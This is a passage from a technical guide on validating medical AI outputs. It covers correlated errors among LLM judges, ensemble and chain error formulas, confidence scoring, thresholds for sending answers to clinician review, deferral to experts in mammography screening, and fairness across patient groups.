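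The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on general exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies.

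Models also make the same mistakes as each other on medical questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and had some of them vote in groups of three. One group combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, from three different companies. Its majority vote was wrong on 29 questions, and on 14 of those all three models chose the same wrong option. When the models were also given text retrieved from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, the vote was wrong on 26 questions, but all three chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. A pipeline that flags a case only when its models disagree would have released all 18 wrong answers. The shared text may have led the models to the same mistakes, though a change of four questions could also be chance.

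In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of deliberately difficult patient cases, most of the seven systems tested picked the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. Six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. Systems probably share fewer wrong answers on ordinary cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and found a mean overlap (shared cases divided by all cases on either list) of 0.24. At that overlap, two models share about 39 of their 100 worst cases.

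### What MedJUDGE found and what it calculates

Li and colleagues' review of 49 studies also recorded how researchers had tested their judges. In 36 studies (73.5%) the judge came from the GPT family, and 27 used only that family. The same number, 36, reported no testing for bias. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three. No study examined whether the judge had access to information about the patient's other illnesses and medicines, or whether it used that information. Li and colleagues call the resulting danger shared ignorance. If a judge and a generator have the same gap in their knowledge, they will agree, and researchers may take the agreement as proof that the judge works.

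None of the 49 studies worked out how the errors of several judges combine, so MedJUDGE, the framework that Li and colleagues propose, supplies formulas. If each of $k$ judges in a chain is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$P_{\text{chain}} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.15 and three judges, this is 39%. For a majority vote of three, the chance of a wrong verdict is

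$$P_{\text{vote}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which comes to 6.1%. (The paper prints 5.7%, having dropped the last term.) If the judges' errors have a correlation of $r$, the vote becomes

$$P_{\text{vote, corr}} \approx P_{\text{vote}} + r\,(p - P_{\text{vote}})$$

When $r$ is 0, nothing changes. When $r$ is 1, the three judges behave as one, and the error rate returns to 15%. When $r$ is 0.6, the error rate is 11.4%, which is a modest gain for running three models.

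The formula for a correlated chain is less reliable:

$$P_{\text{chain, corr}} \approx 1-(1-p)^k\left[1 + r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Correlation lowers the chain's error rate, because errors that fall on the same cases affect fewer cases in total. This formula correctly lowers the rate, from 39% to 19%, although the paper's text says that correlation raises it. The formula fails at high correlation, giving 6% at $r$ = 1, where the rate must be 15%. Adjusting the chain in the same way as the vote gives 24% at $r$ = 0.6, which is a safer estimate.

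Neither input comes from measuring medical judges' errors, and Li and colleagues present both as provisional. They chose the 15% error rate to fit agreement scores on structured documentation tasks, but an agreement score is not an error rate. They took the 0.6 correlation from Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both answered a general exam question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. That figure is not a correlation coefficient, which also depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

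Actual correlations vary by task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on similar tasks, and found average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 for forecasts by three companies' models. For correlations from 0.33 to 0.82, the vote of three in the MedJUDGE example would be wrong in roughly 9% to 13% of cases.

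Kohli also converts correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often dispute, so some of those errors may be differences of opinion.

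### Any flag, most flags or every flag

The 39% for a chain is the chance that at least one of three judges makes a mistake. It matters if every judge must be right, for instance because one checks the facts, another the medicines and the third the wording. If all three validators look for the same errors, whether a faulty answer gets through depends on the release rule. In the table below, the invented service has three validators, each of which flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. MedJUDGE's adjustment for correlation is applied separately to the faulty and the sound answers.

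| When the service flags an answer | Errors released, independent | Errors released, correlation 0.6 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator alone | 80 | 80 | 960 | 960 |
| Any of the three flags it | 3 | 49 | 2,602 | 1,617 |
| At least two flag it | 42 | 65 | 269 | 684 |
| All three flag it | 195 | 126 | 10 | 580 |

If one validator's flag is enough to send an answer to a clinician, the service would release almost no errors if the validators were independent. With a correlation of 0.6 between validators, it still releases 49 errors a day and sends clinicians about 660 more false alarms than a single validator would. Requiring a majority of validators to flag an answer mainly reduces false alarms.

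Majority voting can also discard a correct minority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A rule that flags any disagreement would have sent nearly all of the majority's errors to a human, along with many correct answers.

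MedJUDGE limits the combined error rate according to clinical risk. Tier A, for research and teaching, allows up to 30%. Tier B, for tools whose output a human must verify before clinical use, allows 10%. Tier C, for tools that directly inform care, such as medication safety alerts, allows 5%. The answer about apixaban belongs in tier C, where even the vote of three independent judges would exceed the limit, at 6.1%.

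Li and colleagues describe these limits as starting points that need testing. One problem is that a single error rate combines missed faults with false alarms. Only 4% of the invented service's answers are faulty, so a validator that passed everything would give a wrong verdict on 4% of answers and meet the tier C limit without catching any errors. The service's actual validator gives 1,040 wrong verdicts, or 10.4%, and would fail tier B. A builder should set one limit for the share of faulty answers released and another for false alarms.

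### When a second model helps

Choosing a validator from a different model family helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented service this is 99.1% minus 96%, or 3.1 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

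Asking a model to reconsider may even do harm. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which researchers asked ten models "Are you sure?" without giving them new information. Diagnostic accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

The best medical comparison comes from the NOHARM benchmark (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., *First, do NOHARM*, 2025), which is built from 100 real requests for specialist advice. At least three physicians rated the benefit and harm of each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Individual systems gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. (*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) quotes a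 maximum of 22.2%, which comes from an earlier version of the study that covered 31 models.) More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a claim-by-claim validator is poorly suited to catching.

Wu and colleagues then had models revise their own answers, revise another model's answer, or merge several answers into one. With the same final model and the same number of steps, models scored 2.6 points higher when working on another model's answer than when reviewing their own, on a measure that gives severe errors the most weight. The strength of the final model mattered more than this difference, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone. These reviewers rewrote the answer, so they could add a missing test or spoil good advice. The 2.6-point difference therefore shows that using a different model helps, but it doesn't measure what share of errors a validator would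 catch.

A validator that only flags answers can be weaker than the generator and still be useful, since it cannot replace a good answer with a bad one. It is most likely to catch errors if it has evidence that the generator lacked or didn't use. When Wind and colleagues gave their models no evidence, average accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points between the best and worst model families. With a short explanation written by a clinician, every family scored between 90.4% and 97.0%, and errors that could cause serious harm fell from 12.0% to 2.6% of answers. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so no real search will do as well. But the result shows that a modest model can use a good passage nearly as well as a strong one. A small model given the drug reference could catch a strong generator's claim that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban.

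A cheap validator may match an expensive one only because neither works. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less of an improvement over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a validator when the generator was strong, because both missed most of the generator's errors. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It combined many weak validators and trained one very small model to imitate them, which kept 98.2% of the accuracy gained by combining them. But that system picked the best of many candidate answers to each question, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer is safe to release.

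### Agreement with physicians

Researchers usually test a medical judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians'. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for benchmark questions and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different statistics, so these ranges show a trend but are not on a common scale.

Physicians also disagree with each other, and did so on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, a large test in which they marked whether answers to health questions met set criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). GPT-4.1, a superseded model, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is weak reassurance, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that marked everything as met would therefore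 match a physician's verdict 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians agreed. For this reason, HealthBench reports an F1 score averaged over both verdicts (0.709 for GPT-4.1), which penalises a judge that marks everything as met.

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts to find the cause of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case, and the specialty and the wording of the answer explained almost none of the disagreement. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A builder can therefore raise the ceiling on agreement a little by giving graders the patient's full details, though this factor accounted for only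 about 3% of the variation.

More specific questions also seem to help. In NOHARM, the three ratings of an action fell within a three-point band on a nine-point scale for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. The study's automated grader agreed with physicians on whether an answer included an action slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (kappas of 0.804 and 0.784, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Open-ended scores are much less stable. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which model judges' absolute scores agreed barely better than chance, even though each model was consistent with itself.

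Agreement with physicians still can't expose a mistake that the physicians also make. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models learn from text written by clinicians and may absorb the same misleading habits of thought. It recommends that each site measure the overlap by giving the same cases to its clinicians and its models. MedJUDGE asks for a similar test of the judges in tiers B and C, using cases already labelled by experts. The builder measures each judge's error rate and the correlation between judges, calculates the combined error, and looks for kinds of case, such as rare diseases, in which all the judges fail together.

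## Scoring uncertainty and setting the review threshold

Of the 8,720 answers that pass the invented service's validator each day, 80 are faulty. The service can use a confidence score to send some of those 80 to a clinician, if faulty answers tend to score lower than sound ones. The builder has to choose a score, measure how well it separates faulty answers from sound ones, and decide how low an answer must score to justify the cost of a review.

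### Ways to compute a score

The simplest score is stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the prompt asks the model to give with its answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the number is itself generated text, and a model may write "95" after nearly every answer.

Token-probability scores use the probabilities the model computed while generating its answer. In a multiple-choice exam the answer is one letter, so if the model gave B a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. A variant uses the entropy of the probabilities across all the letters. In a free-text answer, no single token contains the whole answer. Perplexity can be used instead, but it averages over every token, so a long, predictable sentence with one wrong drug name can still score well. Some providers don't disclose token probabilities, so a hospital that uses their models needs another score.

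Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model answers the same question when asked several times, with some randomness in its word choice. A language model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. "Avoid ibuprofen" and "don't take ibuprofen with this drug" share few tokens but belong in one group. The score is the entropy of the groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability. The formula is the same one that CHECK's classifier applies to tokens.

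Suppose the generator answers the question about apixaban ten times. Seven answers advise against ibuprofen, two allow it with food and one allows it for three days, so the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten answers advised against it, the entropy would be 0. Scoring each question this way takes ten answers' worth of computing.

Disagreement can also be measured between models, as in CHECK, which runs the finished text through several models and compares their probabilities. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on conversations from HealthBench, where GPT-4o had rewritten its own answers to include false content while keeping their structure and style. A classifier based on three Llama models was right on 98.4% of the texts, although each of those models does much worse on HealthBench than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's majority verdict over five rewordings of the question was right on 96.2%.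 The test may overstate the accuracy of both methods, because each pair of texts contained an original and a rewrite, and a classifier can learn to recognise rewriting.

A conformal prediction set replaces the score with a list of answers. Suppose the builder has 999 past multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants the list to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. For each past question, the builder computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, then sorts the results and takes the 900th smallest. Say this value is 0.85. For a new question, the list includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.70 to B, 0.20 to C and less to the others, the list is B and C. In general, with $n$ past cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the builder takes the value at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$,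 rounded up, and the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the list contains the correct answer}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are, though a bad model produces long lists. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same pool in no particular order. A new hospital or a new guideline can break that condition. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the miss rate can be 5% for common diseases and 40% for a rare one.

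The guarantee doesn't cover the natural rule of releasing an answer when the list has one option and flagging it otherwise. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new questions produce a one-option list. All 100 permitted misses could fall among those 600, making 17% of the released answers wrong. For free text, the builder also has to define the possible answers first.

### Stated confidence and token probability on medical exams

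Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) used 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam to compare the two scores that take the least computation, in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They asked nine models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability each model gave to its letter. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier and have since been superseded.

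The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, while their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
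|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Token probability did better for every model, and both scores improved as the models became more accurate. The advantage held in Chinese and French and on Indian exam questions, but it shrank for small models on exams from mainland China, where Phi-3-Mini's token probability scored 0.56.

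Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, found stated confidence just as weak with a different prompt. They took 655 licensing questions from five specialties, had GPT-4 reword each one twice, and asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options. The models put an average of 76.1% on their answer when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. The largest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, and one small model, Qwen2-7B, was more confident when it was wrong. These models are also out of date. In the first study, better models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, so current models' scores may be useful enough, but a builder would need to test this on the model in use.

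### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if wrong answers score lower than right ones. A score can have one property without the other. In the data of Omar and colleagues, Qwen2-72B had an average confidence of 57.7% and an accuracy of 57.8%, so on average it was almost perfectly calibrated. But its confidence averaged 58.6% for right answers and 56.5% for wrong ones, so no threshold would have separated them. A score that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated.

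Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct calibration. The builder divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on past cases, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction, this moves every probability towards or away from 50% but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help tell errors from correct predictions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested a model that marks blood vessels in retinal images and found that temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error and did not improve the choice of pixels to refer to a human.

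A different source of uncertainty did improve it. One method, called dropout, ran the model 30 times with random parts switched off. The other ran it on six flipped or rotated copies of the image and measured how much the results varied. The copies ranked errors better, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.722, and took about a third of the time. With a threshold adapted to each image, referring 25% of the pixels removed about 80% of the errors. (A clinician could hardly review scattered pixels, so the figure is better evidence about the score than about a workflow.)

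Maganti's conclusion that calibration is the wrong target for deferral holds if a service sends the lowest-scoring 10% of its answers to a clinician, because only the order of the scores matters. A service that compares the cost of a review with the chance of an error also needs calibration, because it uses the scores as probabilities.

Neither property helps with contamination, the errors described earlier that a model has learned as thoroughly as the truth, because every score in this section measures how settled an answer is. The generator gives such an error a high token probability and repeats it in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy is 0. Other models trained on the same documents give the same answer, and the conformal list contains only that answer. GPT-4o gave about 13% of its wrong exam answers a token probability above the study's best cut-off, a value that rounds to 100%.

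### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage (the share of answers released without review) and selective risk (the error rate among them) both depend on how well the score ranks. Bentegeac and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o show what a better ranking buys. For each score they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, treating the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. Per 1,000 questions, of which GPT-4o got about 110 wrong, their rates work out as follows:

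| Score | Answers released | Errors released | Answers flagged | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 616 | 29 | 384 | 81 |
| Token probability | 717 | 14 | 283 | 96 |

With token probability, coverage rises from 62% to 72% and selective risk falls from 4.7% to 2.0%, so a clinician would review fewer answers and see more of the errors.

CHECK's classifier produced similar results. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's answers to US licensing questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, into ten equal bands by their estimated chance of being a hallucination.

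| Band | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest 30% of hallucination scores | Above 96% |
| Middle 30% | 86–96% |
| Highest 40% | 70–87% |

The score clearly ranks the answers, but up to 4% of those in the safest bands may be wrong. The exam can't show whether the true figure is lower, since clinicians who reviewed it found that about 4% of its questions lacked necessary information and another 3% may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

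A system can retry or recheck a low-scoring question before sending it to a clinician. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the doubtful 40% of questions twelve times each and took the most common answer, which raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 decline to answer medical exam questions. When a model declined, the system rechecked the question against a structured database of medical concepts, and accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. A second attempt can shorten the review queue, but the builder then has to test the score again because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

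### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $E$ the cost of an error that reaches the patient, $R$ the cost of a review, and $c$ the share of errors that the reviewing clinician catches. If the service releases the answer, its expected cost is $pE$. If a clinician reviews it, the service pays $R$ and still bears the cost of the errors that the clinician misses, which is $p(1-c)E$. Review is cheaper when

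$$pE > R + p(1-c)E$$

Subtracting $p(1-c)E$ from both sides leaves $pcE > R$, so the rule is to review when

$$p > \frac{R}{cE}$$

In the invented service, a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, so a four-minute review costs $8. If an error costs $1,000 on average and the clinician catches 70% of errors, the threshold is 8 / (0.7 × 1,000), or about 1.1%. With a calibrated score, the service should review every answer whose confidence is below 98.9%.

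| Change from the starting values | Review when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| A review costs $4 | 0.6% |
| A review costs $16 | 2.3% |
| An error costs $200 | 5.7% |
| An error costs $10,000 | 0.11% |
| The clinician catches 90% of errors | 0.9% |
| The clinician catches 35% of errors | 2.3% |

Halving the catch rate has the same effect as doubling the price of a review. A careless reviewer is therefore a reason to review fewer answers, because each review catches fewer errors. The cost of an error matters most because it varies most. Wrong advice about taking a tablet with food might cost a few dollars, while a missed bleeding risk might cost hundreds of thousands, so a single threshold will be wrong for most answers. A service can set a separate value of $E$ for each type of question.

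The formula assumes that clinicians never spoil a correct answer. If they turn a share $s$ of correct answers into wrong ones, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{R + sE}{(c+s)E}$$

With $s$ at 1%, this is 2.5%, more than double the original.

The rule supports the basic design of the invented service. Before any check, 4% of answers are faulty, so every answer would be worth reviewing. After the validator, the flagged answers have a 25% chance of error and the passed ones 0.9%, which is just under the threshold. Suppose a confidence score then picks out a tenth of the passed answers, 872 a day, and these contain 40 of the 80 remaining errors. Each of these answers has a 4.6% chance of error. Reviewing them costs about $7,000 a day and catches 28 errors, a benefit worth $28,000. Coverage falls from 87% to 78%, and selective risk falls from 0.9% to 0.5%.

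To be 95% confident that the chance of error is really below 1.1%, a builder would need to check about 260 past answers with scores near the threshold and find them all correct. At the threshold for a $10,000 error, the number is about 2,600. For the most serious errors, no realistic amount of past data would justify releasing an answer on its score alone, so the builder is better off sending a clinician every question that could lead to one.

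### Mammograms that AI reads only when it is certain

The largest studies of routing cases by confidence have been in breast screening. The task suits this approach because the decision is whether or not to recall the woman for more tests, radiologists normally read each exam twice, and later diagnoses show which decisions were wrong.

In August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands published a test on 41,469 mammography screening exams from Utrecht, dated between 2003 and 2018. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the method. The AI estimated the probability of cancer for each exam and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty score that worked best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. The AI made the recall decision alone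 when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the exam as usual when it was high. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

The AI was certain about 38% of the exams, which reduced radiologists' reading by the same share. Recall was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for two radiologists, and cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI's AUROC for finding cancer was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. The certain exams contained slightly more cancers per 1,000 than the uncertain ones, so they were not simply the healthy ones.

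Three cancers show how the uncertainty score works. The AI gave two of them cancer scores of 40 and 44, too low for a recall, but their uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 would have sent both exams to radiologists. The third, an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman, scored 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the hybrid system would not have recalled her. It was the only cancer found at screening that the system would have missed in this way. The first radiologist had also judged her breast normal, and only the second had seen the problem.

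The Dutch test was retrospective, and Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that nobody examined the women whom only the AI would have recalled, so their true outcomes are uncertain. Their own study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and raised an alert on the most suspicious 1.5% if the radiologist had judged them unsuspicious. It gave no opinion on the rest. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

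In this study radiologists still read the exams tagged as normal, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 on the others. They found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 exams tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. At the invented service's price of $8 a review, finding one such cancer costs about $47,000, or twice that with two readers. Whether that is too much depends on $E$, the cost of a delayed diagnosis. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving these exams unread, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall was 15% lower.

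A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), applied both reading strategies to each of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, exams that the software classified as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised recalls for further tests by 14.8%, so more healthy women were called back. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% and reports that the increase stayed within the trial's preset limit, but the trial's abstract reports that it exceeded the limit. According to the abstract, recall rose in ordinary mammograms but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form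 of the scan. The evidence for this workload saving is stronger than for the Dutch one because the Spanish trial was prospective.

Thresholds also don't always transfer between sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then on live exams at 12 sites, where it did not affect care. The live exams differed enough from the past ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Operators of a text service should expect to recalibrate whenever its patients, questions or generator change.

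### Learning to defer

The threshold formula uses one catch rate for every case, but clinicians catch errors more reliably in some cases than in others. If the reviewing pharmacists catch 90% of errors about drug interactions and 20% of errors about rare genetic diseases, the $8 review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 0.9% for drug interactions and above 4% for rare genetic diseases. Learning to defer builds this difference into the system's training.

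Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, contrast it with an older rule that C. K. Chow studied in 1970. Chow's rule gives each referral a fixed cost, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, and accepts a prediction only if its chance of error is below that fraction. With an $8 review and a $1,000 error, the fraction is 0.8%, which is the earlier formula with a reviewer who catches everything. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the expert's own chance of being right. If reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when

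$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{expert is right} \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability of the most likely answer $y$ given the case $x$. When the model is 90% sure, the case goes to the expert if the expert is right on 95% of such cases, and stays with the model if the expert is right on 80%.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add one more possible output, "defer", to the model's list of answers. The training data contain the correct answer for each case and the answer that the expert gave. Training minimises

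$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - m \log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the model can lower $L$ only by giving more probability to the correct answer. When the expert was right, it can also do so by deferring. A model with limited capacity therefore concentrates on the cases where experts fail.

One could instead train a model normally, then compare separate estimates of its confidence and the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag use an invented example to show where this falls short. Patients come from two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the patients fits neither group well. A model trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

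The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) studied in hypothetical medical settings. CoDoC leaves the existing AI unchanged. It learns at which confidence scores clinicians are more reliable than the AI, using past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. On a large set of past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis tests, also on past data, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems.

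*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early disease. Dividing the cases accordingly reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. A confidence threshold alone would not have produced this division, because it does not account for radiologists' weaknesses.

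The method needs records of experts' decisions, and these become outdated. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated radiologists tiring over a working week of reading chest X-rays. A standard system sent them cases at an almost constant rate, while an adaptive one sent more when they were accurate and fewer as they tired. The simulation exaggerated the fatigue to make the difference between the methods clear, so the size of the benefit in a real department is unknown.

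In 2026, six years after Mozannar and Sontag's paper, most tests of learning to defer still relied on simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes itself as the first test of the method on real medical images with human readers' annotations. That claim depends on a narrow definition of the method, because CoDoC had already used clinicians' real opinions. Data on real clinicians are even harder to collect for free-text answers. A hospital would need a record of which errors its clinicians caught and missed for each type of question.

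### Unequal uncertainty between groups

In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain score. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups that are under-represented in the training data, so a threshold that looks neutral sends people in those groups to manual review more often. In one of its examples, credit applicants from these groups wait longer and depend more on the judgement of an individual loan officer. The paper argues that this can amount to unlawful discrimination under UK equality law.

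A stricter threshold can also reduce accuracy for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that it can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves. Suppose an X-ray model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Among 100 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain yet, it gets 60 right. Because the drain is missing, it is confident in 30 of its 40 wrong answers but only 20 of its 60 right ones. If the service releases only the confident answers, accuracy for these patients falls from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy can still rise because they are a small share of all patients.

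One reply is that some groups have harder cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of a system that predicts how pupils will do on mathematics questions, set its threshold to withhold 20% of predictions. The share withheld was 19–22% for each gender group, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The study attributes the rise to harder mathematics and does not consider it unfair. The same argument applies to mammograms of dense breasts, which are harder for anyone to read. It is weaker where the model is uncertain only because its developers collected too little data from a group, since more data would fix that.

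Another response is to make the model equally accurate for all groups before setting the threshold. The 2020 study found that selective release can still work well if the model has this equal accuracy when it answers everything. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, names the training method that the study used, group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. The developer normally has to know the groups in advance. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) proposes a deferral system for medical images that weighs accuracy, fairness between groups and clinicians' workload together, and can be used without knowing a patient's group.

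*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the confidence threshold. Its system withholds a yes-or-no prediction only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both a uniform "yes" and a uniform "no" for the patient's subgroup, so small groups no longer lose predictions merely because they are small. The serious drawback in medicine is that a group with very little data has too little evidence to reject either answer, so its members would get an automatic answer when a clinician's opinion is most useful.

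Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction to a human decision-maker and mark the uncertain ones with a warning. They consider this legally safer than withholding the prediction, but are unsure whether it improves decisions. A medical pipeline that shows the clinician the flagged draft already does part of this, although nobody reviews the answers that pass the check. It is less clear than in lending which group is worse off, because a clinician can examine the patient or order a test, whereas a loan officer can't know whether an applicant will default. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and under the Dutch scheme the women with uncertain scores are the ones who get two.

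The NHS study found no systematic differences between demographic groups in how well Google's system performed, which suggests that large gaps are avoidable in breast screening. But it tested the AI's readings, not a rule that releases only the certain ones. A service that uses such a rule should calculate coverage and selective risk separately for each group. Lower coverage for a group means more waiting for its patients and more work for clinicians. Higher selective risk means that a larger share of the answers released to the group without clinician review are wrong. A separate threshold for that group can reduce this risk only if its wrong answers tend to score lower than its right ones.

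## Organising the clinician's review

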